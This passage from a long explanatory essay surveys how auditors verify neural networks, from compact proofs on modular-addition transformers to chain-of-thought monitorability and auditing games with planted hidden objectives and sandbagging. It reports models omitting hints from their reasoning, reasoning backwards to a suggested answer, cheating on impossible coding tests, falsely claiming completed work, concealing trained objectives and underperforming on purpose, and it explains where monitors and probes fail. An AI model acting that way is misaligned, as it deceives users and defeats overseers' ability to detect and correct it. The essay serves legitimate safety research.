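Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the same standard to modular addition. They point out that earlier readings described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but confirmed how the layer turns one into the other only by running it on every input. In their explanation of pizza networks, the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the units' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole curve. In the limit of infinitely many units, the area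 is exactly proportional to the cosine score in the clock formula.

This allowed Yip and colleagues to put a guaranteed limit on the layer's error without trying all pairs of numbers, in time proportional to the number of parameters. Their minimum standard was only that this limit be smaller than the quantity the layer computes. They also found that the pizza networks use an extra frequency, twice each main one, to compensate for pairs that are nearly opposite. The extra frequency makes these networks' scores more like a clock network's, which may explain part of the disagreement about whether the two procedures differ.

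### What a reading adds to checking every input

An auditor who wants to know only whether the network adds correctly modulo 113 should run it on all 12,769 input pairs. This takes moments, requires only black-box access and gives the exact accuracy. The network has about 18 parameters for every possible input, so reading it is far more work than testing it.

The advantage shifts as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could check everything. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, 69 billion times as many, but by their formula the cost of the cubic proof grows only about sixfold. The reading then replaces a test that nobody could run. (The guarantee might be weaker for longer inputs.)

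A compact proof also accounts for exceptions that sampling would miss, because it counts every input as a mistake unless it proves the network's answer correct. A hidden exception therefore can't make the guaranteed accuracy too high. However, a guarantee of 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers, while the networks made about 13,000 on average. An operator could hide a fault that affects a few inputs within that margin, and to find it the auditor would have to check each input whose answer wasn't proven correct.

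An auditor who knows the mechanism can also find the inputs on which an error-free network is closest to a mistake. In a pizza network, these are pairs that are nearly opposite on several circles at once. If the operator later compresses the network or runs it with less precise arithmetic, an auditor should test those pairs first. The auditor could also identify them from the network's scores, but not from a list of its correct answers.

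### Where full readings stop

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more mechanisms for harder tasks. Such work can fail on surprisingly small models. In January 2026, ARC, the research group that funded Gross and colleagues' work, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take in a series of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

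ARC accepts a reading of a network as an explanation only if it leads to an estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from the parameters. ARC then checks whether random sampling with the same amount of computing would have given a better estimate. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, the calculation gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match that estimate. ARC considers a 32-parameter network more or less understood.

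ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others track the maximum with a different number left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's units didn't match those in the handmade one, and the remaining 11 units were mostly too interconnected to separate. For this network, ARC would consider an estimate as efficient as sampling to be a major breakthrough.

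The network with 227,000 parameters is easier to read than the one with 432 partly because Nanda and colleagues accepted approximations and didn't have to calculate the network's accuracy from them. The task probably matters too. In modular addition, a few frequencies recur in hundreds of units, so one formula describes many parameters. Few tasks that matter to an auditor are likely to be so regular. ARC points out that language models easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to understand such models fully should first be able to understand the small networks that do the same tasks.

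Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe the original model's activations as combinations of a few features. An auditor would then have to account for the crosscoder's errors, which could build up as the errors in the hand-written proofs do.

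*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers of the kind that checked the ACAS Xu networks to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs. The verifier instead proves that the circuit agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs, or that the two still agree when activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. The method can also guarantee that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. In experiments on image models, these circuits were much more robust than those from standard methods. The proof only establishes that the circuit agrees with the network, so someone still has to work out what the circuit computes and whether that is what the network should be doing.

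## Language models that answer without written working

An auditor might ask a language model to explain how it reached an answer, which isn't possible with a small transformer that only adds modulo 113. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared one such explanation with the model's internal steps. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95.

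### Two paths to one sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds two numbers without writing out the steps, it uses several paths at the same time. One path estimates the answer's approximate size, and another works out the last digit exactly.

The researchers needed white-box access to see this. They trained a second model to describe the first one's activations as combinations of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They then ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the main steps were these:

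1. Features for the approximate size of the numbers activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60.
2. That feature activated another one for sums near 92.
3. Features for the last digits activated a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activated a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. The two results combined to give 95.

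A rough estimate is enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The nearest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away.

The addition-table feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal Polymer, the model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature influences the last digit.

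Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools instead of the model. It takes a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### The model's explanation

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers repeated their analysis for the answer in this conversation and found the same features, with the rough estimate and the last digit on separate paths.

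Every step of the explanation is correct arithmetic, so an auditor who checked it line by line would find no mistake. But as far as the researchers could tell, it doesn't describe what the model did. They suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but nobody had written instructions for adding numbers inside a network, so it developed its own method in training.

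The answer doesn't show which method produced it, and some wrong answers wouldn't either. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and the model's method would also give 85 if its rough estimate were 89 instead of 92.

This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. A reasoning trace comes first, and the model can use it as it continues, so the trace may be part of the calculation. The same research found one trace that was part of the calculation and one that was misleading. In the first case, the problem required the square root of 0.64. The trace used the square root of 64, and the features showed the model calculating it.

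In the second case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine internally. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the features showed that it had got this number by working backwards from 4 and 5. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested other final answers, the traces changed to arrive at those. In the square-root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

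### Hints that don't appear in the trace

Changing a suggested answer requires only black-box access, so it works as a general test of whether traces are complete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others used this test on a larger scale. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor had chosen option D. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it. In these cases, the trace usually didn't mention the hint.

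This design is less conclusive when a model's answers vary from run to run, because the model might have chosen D anyway. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, works out how much an auditor can still conclude. Suppose a model guesses among four options without the hint, so it chooses D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it chooses D in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of runs.

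The auditor sees only the two rates, 25% and 85%. They differ by 60 percentage points, so the hint must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the times the model chose D. The true share is 80/85, or about 94%, but the auditor can't know that from the answers. Someone who reads the traces should therefore find evidence of the hint in at least 71% of these cases. If they find it in only 35%, either the traces omit at least half of the evidence they should contain, or the reader missed it.

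An auditor who has no trace can still compare answers with and without the hint, which shows that the hint influences the model and roughly how often. To learn whether the hint decided a particular answer, the auditor needs the trace or white-box access, and the trace may not mention the hint.

### Measuring what a model can do without a trace

A language model can also answer without writing out any reasoning, either because someone has switched the reasoning off or because the model goes straight to the answer. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measures how hard a task can be before models can no longer do it this way. It expresses difficulty as the time a person would need for the task.

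The model must answer each question immediately. The researchers compare its success with the human time t for the task and fit a curve of the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, success is 50%, so a horizon of three minutes means that the model immediately solves about half of the tasks that take a person three minutes. The fit gives each benchmark, or set of similar questions, equal weight and corrects for lucky guesses, so a score of 62.5% on questions with four options counts as 50%. Repeating the fit thousands of times on random redraws of the data shows how uncertain h is.

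OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. In September 2026, the same team tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, where "no-CoT" means without a chain of thought.

The suite was too easy to measure Astra well. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks on which it might have failed. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a very shallow slope (s = 0.276). According to this curve, Astra would immediately solve about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

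The team considered success on such long tasks implausible, so it added ten hypothetical benchmarks. Each has 500 questions that would take a person a fixed time, between 2 and 96 hours, and the team assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The team guesses that the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

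These figures depend heavily on the invented data. With one hypothetical benchmark instead of ten, the estimate rises to between 1.1 and 1.6 hours, depending on how long the benchmark's tasks are. With twenty, it falls to between 13 and 28 minutes. A reader of the post objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict a score of zero on long tasks, so the assumption must be based on other evidence. The team replied that they can learn little from the curve when most tasks are too easy, and that Astra already fails many short puzzles. That is a good reason to distrust the 2.5-hour estimate, but it doesn't establish how many failures to add. The team concedes that its approach isn't very principled.

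Astra's range of 8 minutes to 1 hour also lies entirely within GPT-5.5's interval, so the two horizons alone are weak evidence of progress. The scores on individual benchmarks are much better evidence:

| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | No usable estimate |
| ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles | 28% | 92% | No usable estimate |
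| ARC-AGI-2, harder visual puzzles | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number puzzles similar to sudoku) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The team used a different prompt for Astra and took one answer per question instead of eight, but it doesn't think either change affected the results much.

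The mathematics estimate of 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41) is the most useful because it doesn't depend on hypothetical tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, estimated a similar 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The Institute warned that its estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Leaked problems could have inflated the 24-minute estimate too.

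The increase came sooner than the researchers expected. The median prediction in *Think Fast*, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Do hard tasks force reasoning into the trace?

An auditor who reads traces needs grounds to believe that they contain the important reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument for this based on how transformers work. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

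A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, the model can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes a word. That word then becomes part of the input and goes back to the first layer, so the model can store intermediate results in its written working and continue the calculation. A task that requires more consecutive steps than the layers allow is therefore impossible without written working. Since models learn to write from human text, people can normally read this working.

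Korbak and colleagues distinguish a necessity to think out loud, where a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, from a propensity, where it writes out reasoning it could have done internally. The distinction matters to an auditor because a propensity can disappear with the next round of training. They argue that the most serious harms, such as sabotage that involves planning ahead, probably require enough reasoning that a model would have to write it out.

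The time horizons show that a task can be quite hard before a trace becomes necessary, though they don't refute the argument about layers. In the lookup test, where each step depends on the previous result, Astra handled chains of up to ten steps without a mistake. On competition mathematics, it succeeds about half the time on problems that take a person 24 minutes. An auditor can no longer assume that a model did only simple reasoning because it produced no trace.

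Human time is also a poor measure of the number of consecutive steps a task requires, which is what matters for the argument. Astra's horizon is 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only 15 seconds for KenKen. Solving a KenKen puzzle often means trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails. On a 24-minute mathematics problem, a person may spend most of the time looking for the right idea, which a model may recall. If so, the tasks that still require a trace are those with long chains of dependent steps, and these don't include every task that takes people a long time.

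Another of the team's experiments shows that extra text can help a model even when the text contains no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics question, Astra's score rose by 12.4 percentage points. The numbers give the model more positions where it can compute in parallel, but no more layers.

Korbak and colleagues predicted that fewer tasks would require a trace as models did more of their reasoning internally. They warned too about new designs that let a model take more consecutive steps before writing anything. Astra makes limited use of one such technique, recurrent depth, which runs some layers more than once. OpenAI believes this has had little effect on how much the traces reveal, and attributes the change mainly to the model's greater ability.

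People disagree about how much an unwritten horizon of this length matters. One commenter on the Astra estimate argued that even four minutes of planning is enough for a model to consider a harmful action, and that it could do so repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning or an ambitious research project, if companies monitor their models competently. The two views are compatible, because a model working on a long project has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, whether in a trace, in files or in the actions themselves, but it may make a single bad decision without leaving anything to read. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

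### Monitors that read traces and monitors that don't

OpenAI has measured how much the trace adds. Guan and colleagues used a language model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, as a monitor to check another model's work for a particular property. They gave the monitor only the trace in one version, only the model's actions and final answer in another, and all of these in a third.

The score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the property and does not flag 90% of the cases without it scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

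Each test requires a way to know how the model reached its answer without relying on the trace. Some tests compare the model's answers with and without a hint. Others set an impossible task, such as writing a program that must run faster than any program could, so the model must have cheated if its program passes the checks. In one such case, the model considered tampering with the clock and noted in its trace that this was arguably cheating. In another, the trace contained no sign of cheating, and the model told the user that it had fixed the problem.

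OpenAI's study summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that monitoring reasoning traces was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone in almost every setting. Monitors that saw only the trace also did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Monitors that saw traces, actions and answers generally did best.

The size of this advantage depends partly on the questions. Several tests are about whether a hint influenced the model or which theorem it used, and a final answer often contains no evidence of either. The comparison therefore shows that an auditor who wants to know why a model did something learns much more from the trace, but it doesn't show that watching actions is a poor way to catch harmful ones.

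Even with the trace, monitors did very poorly at detecting when a model had changed its judgement of a personal conflict to please the user. They also missed cases where a model falsely claimed to have done a task after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie is simple and probably requires no written reasoning, which fits the distinction between necessity and propensity.

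Detection improved when the researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor both the answer and the new trace. Most of the improvement came from the trace, and detection improved less when the monitor saw only the answer. As with 36 + 59, what the model told the user was a less reliable guide than other evidence.

Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model with more time to reason could match a larger one with less, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. Guan and colleagues describe monitoring as generally quite unreliable when traces are short or absent.

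Astra writes less before it answers, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, that these written traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI continues to use monitors that check actions as well as traces, and reports that those checking only actions work better on Astra than before. But it warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

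The UK AI Security Institute sees the same trend in the models it tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

Outside auditors often can't read a model's reasoning traces. Guan and colleagues left out several well-known models from other companies, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3, because their developers release only summaries of the traces. Outsiders auditing these models have to rely mostly on the answers.

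### What a correct answer establishes

In one of OpenAI's test questions, a muon, a short-lived particle with an average lifetime of 2 millionths of a second, travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory before it decays. The task is to find its speed. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives 500 million metres per second, which is faster than light. The correct answer is about 257 million, because a fast-moving muon lives longer as seen from the laboratory.

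An auditor can check this number without knowing anything about the model. A correct answer also makes it very likely that the model took relativity into account, since the number is hard to guess. But the experts who prepared the question listed three ways to solve it that all give the same answer.

An auditor cannot check the answers to many questions, such as who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. The auditor can still find a fault by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, as with the hints and the rewritten power grids.

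An auditor could easily check Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 through it and reporting its exact accuracy on them. The result would be the same if the model carried digits, as it claimed, and might be the same for a model that used another method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that these models add by a version of the clock procedure found in small transformers.

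How a model adds matters once the sums get longer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models rely on a rule that looks only one digit ahead. A model writes a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so each digit depends on whether the digits after it produce a carry. In 347 + 258, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones digits do. Since 7 + 8 is 15, they do, and the answer is 605. A rule that looks only at the tens can't determine whether the answer starts with 5 or 6.

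When two numbers with random digits are added, the next column leaves the carry uncertain 10% of the time, when its digits add up to exactly 9. With three numbers, carries can be as large as 2, and the share rises to 20%. With four, it is 30%. This agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' observation that the rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. An auditor who had checked thousands of sums of two numbers could report the model's accuracy on them correctly and still be badly wrong about its accuracy on sums of five numbers. An auditor who knew the rule would have known which sums to try next.

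## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

An auditor can check a model's sums by doing the arithmetic, but has no known answer to check against when looking for a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed. If the audit finds nothing, that result alone can't show whether the model is harmless or the auditor missed something.

Auditing games test audits against a known answer. A red team trains a behaviour into a model, and a blue team has to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can therefore measure how often audits succeed and compare auditors who have different kinds of access. They call the altered models "model organisms", after the species that biologists study in place of others.

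### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known auditing game, run at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and others planted in a language model the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during some kinds of training, and their biases lead them to give higher scores to answers with certain irrelevant features. The model had learned of 52 such biases, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). Its makers had also trained it not to admit its objective.

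*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and they used interpretability tools, searches of the data and attempts to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The training data helped the auditors because it included documents that described the biases. A team that found these documents could read about the rule instead of inferring it from behaviour, so its verdict could depend on knowing part of how the rule was derived. Auditors of ordinary models rarely have this advantage, because developers don't document faults they don't know about.

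The fourth team lacked both the data and the internals, so the game can't show which of the two mattered more. The team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Repeating the game would help, but people can't play again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language-model agent that plays an auditing game, in which it tries to find a model's hidden objective. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it found signs in the interpretability tools' output that the model recommends bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools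 and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic warns that the agent may succeed less often elsewhere, because it was developed on this game.

### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

AuditBench is a collection of 56 altered models, so its results don't depend on a single planted objective. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies flatter users, others invent citations on AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the team trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the copies not to disclose the behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

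The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it has one additional tool. At the end of each audit it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool, in addition to chat | What it does | Success |
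|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The helper writes many opening passages and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target has to continue an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three, without a helper | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
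| Petri | The agent reads the results of another auditing program's conversations with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is the only tool in the table that needs white-box access. The agent also tried four other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features a person can recognise. The easiest group of models was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On this group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

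Text completion with a helper, one of the best black-box tools, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models but helped much less with models trained on conversations. The hardest models to audit were the conversation-trained ones that had also received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

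These differences suggest that the best tools work partly by recovering training material. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent auditing it had only black-box access. When the agent used user sampling with a helper, the model produced messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such people. This clue from the training data led the agent to compare how the model treated users from different companies, and it found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs. Plain chat rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped.

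### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

An agent can fail to identify a behaviour even when its tools produce the right evidence. One model in AuditBench cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

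Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents took it for flattery and reported the wrong behaviour.

Tools can also distract the agent. Using only plain chat, it found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 when it could also read summaries of Petri's results. When agents read the summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often, and much of that questioning pursued ideas from the summaries. Petri did help the agent identify a model's tendency to give in to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

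In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. The percentages in the table therefore depend on both the tool and how well the agent uses it, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, finding that an automated auditor's results can change with the context it receives.

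### Two models, one of them altered

In another kind of game, the blue team gets two similar models and has to say which one the red team altered. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of this game, two with image classifiers and four with language models. The red team could give hints, such as a statistic about the training data or a topic to ask about. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the same work under the title *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

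| Altered model | Best result | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies any image with a small red triangle as a truck | Right model in 82% of cases, or 100% with a hint | Not essential |
| Image classifier that small changes fool easily | Right model | None |
| Language model with secret instructions about its user | Full instructions | None |
| Claims that incurable diseases can be cured | More happy endings in stories about cancer patients | Needed |
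| Promotes the detergent brand Tide | Invented companies named after Tide | Needed |
| Knows nothing about Harry Potter | Missing knowledge of the book titles | Strong hint needed |

The method that worked on the image classifiers was a standard attack that requires white-box access. It calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The blue team compared how the two models responded to the changed images. A hint about the training data raised the method's accuracy to 100%. Trucks made up 28% of the altered model's training images, compared with 10% of the normal model's, so the blue team looked only at trucks. The attack identified the altered model but did not reveal the triangle.

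Other methods that examine the image models did worse. One picked the right model in 9 of 15 pairs and another in 11 of 15. Random guessing would do at least as well about 30% and 6% of the time, respectively.

No equally general test worked for the language models. An unwanted behaviour can concern any topic, so a hint about the topic greatly narrows the search, as training records would in the example with 1,000 branches. Once the blue team knew roughly what to ask about, ordinary conversation often exposed the behaviour, while most methods that examined the models' internals remained inconclusive.

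According to the abstract, effective audits of language models need hints, but the blue team extracted the secret instructions with black-box access and no hint. That task was probably easier because the instructions were text in the model's input, whereas the other behaviours were in its parameters. All these results come from single rounds with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

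### A game with harmless models in it

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent can get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which matters if a developer relies on the test to decide whether a model is dangerous.

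The red team supplied five models. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, though the harmless ones could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified one model correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless. It missed one of the sandbagging models and classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

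The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This time the blue team classified two of the five models correctly.

Taylor and colleagues found the probes significantly more effective than black-box methods. The probes correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but they also responded to the odd habits of the harmless models, so the blue team didn't know which signals to trust. The researchers recommend that developers train on correct answers as a precaution, since removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't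 provide reliable error rates.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit and that fuller access allows much more scrutiny. Google took a very different position in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

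The games support the claim that black-box access is insufficient. Auditors using the best black-box tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of audits, even with ten guesses per audit. An auditor who can only chat with the model would miss it in almost two thirds of audits.

It is less clear whether fuller access helps. The most direct evidence against this is that the three best tools in AuditBench are black-box tools, and that some white-box tools made the agent perform worse. But AuditBench gave the agent only one tool at a time, so it compares individual tools rather than levels of access. An auditor with white-box access can use all the black-box tools too. The best tool, text completion, also requires control over the raw text that the model receives, so an outside auditor who has only an ordinary chat service can't use it.

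AuditBench also left out examining the training data and training the model further, two methods that Casper and colleagues list among the benefits of fuller access. Both did well in other games. Searching the data was key to Anthropic's game, and further training was the blue team's best method for detecting sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal a planted behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. If this result holds, auditors may be able to work without the hints that the paired language models required. The method has yet to be compared with others.

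The evidence therefore supports Casper and colleagues more strongly on training data and further training than on reading activations. It also supports their demand that audit reports state the auditor's access and methods. The same agent found the planted behaviour in 22% to 58% of audits, depending on the tool, so a report that an audit found nothing means little without that information.

### Behavioural tests and the law

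The dispute matters for regulation because laws increasingly require developers to assess and document the risks of their models. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and SB-53, a Californian law on advanced AI. It concludes that these increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while auditors can mostly offer only behavioural tests.

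Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that behavioural tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective and doesn't deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one, much as the two possible rules in CoinRun earned the same reward in training. Behavioural evidence is also weaker when models recognise tests, because they may behave differently in tests than in use. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some ability, or to measure bias and robustness within stated limits.

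This argument about evidence is sound, but the claim about what the law demands is less well supported. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with documents or its own assurances, even if nobody can verify the underlying claim. By their account, SB-53 relies on disclosure, whereas an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required outside parties to determine whether a model was safe. Laws that rely on disclosure may not demand proof of absence, in which case the danger is that the public takes a company's compliance as proof.

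One reply is that regulators don't need certainty. In aviation and medicine, they accept good tests combined with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu answer that people understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than they understand how advanced AI fails. Another reply is that developers can limit what a model can do so that it can't cause great harm, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as compatible with their view, though such limits don't show whether the model has a hidden objective.

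They take most seriously the objection that evidence from a model's internals may be just as fragile. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers such a probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The detection and false-alarm rates also come from the conditions in which researchers tested the probes, and the sandbagging game shows how an opponent can make the probes less reliable.

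Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of evidence:

- A probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon.
- Changes to the activations identify the parts of the model that produce the behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after its safety training checks that the mechanism appeared during that training.

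An independent party would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. They think this is partly feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

The proposal only partly addresses the problem it starts from, because it covers only claims that an auditor can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses these requests". It could make some safety claims more trustworthy, but it would leave unverified the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most, such as "the model has no hidden objective". They say they would reconsider their position if behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release. The best method in AuditBench is a step in that direction, but it still misses 42% of planted behaviours.

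### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

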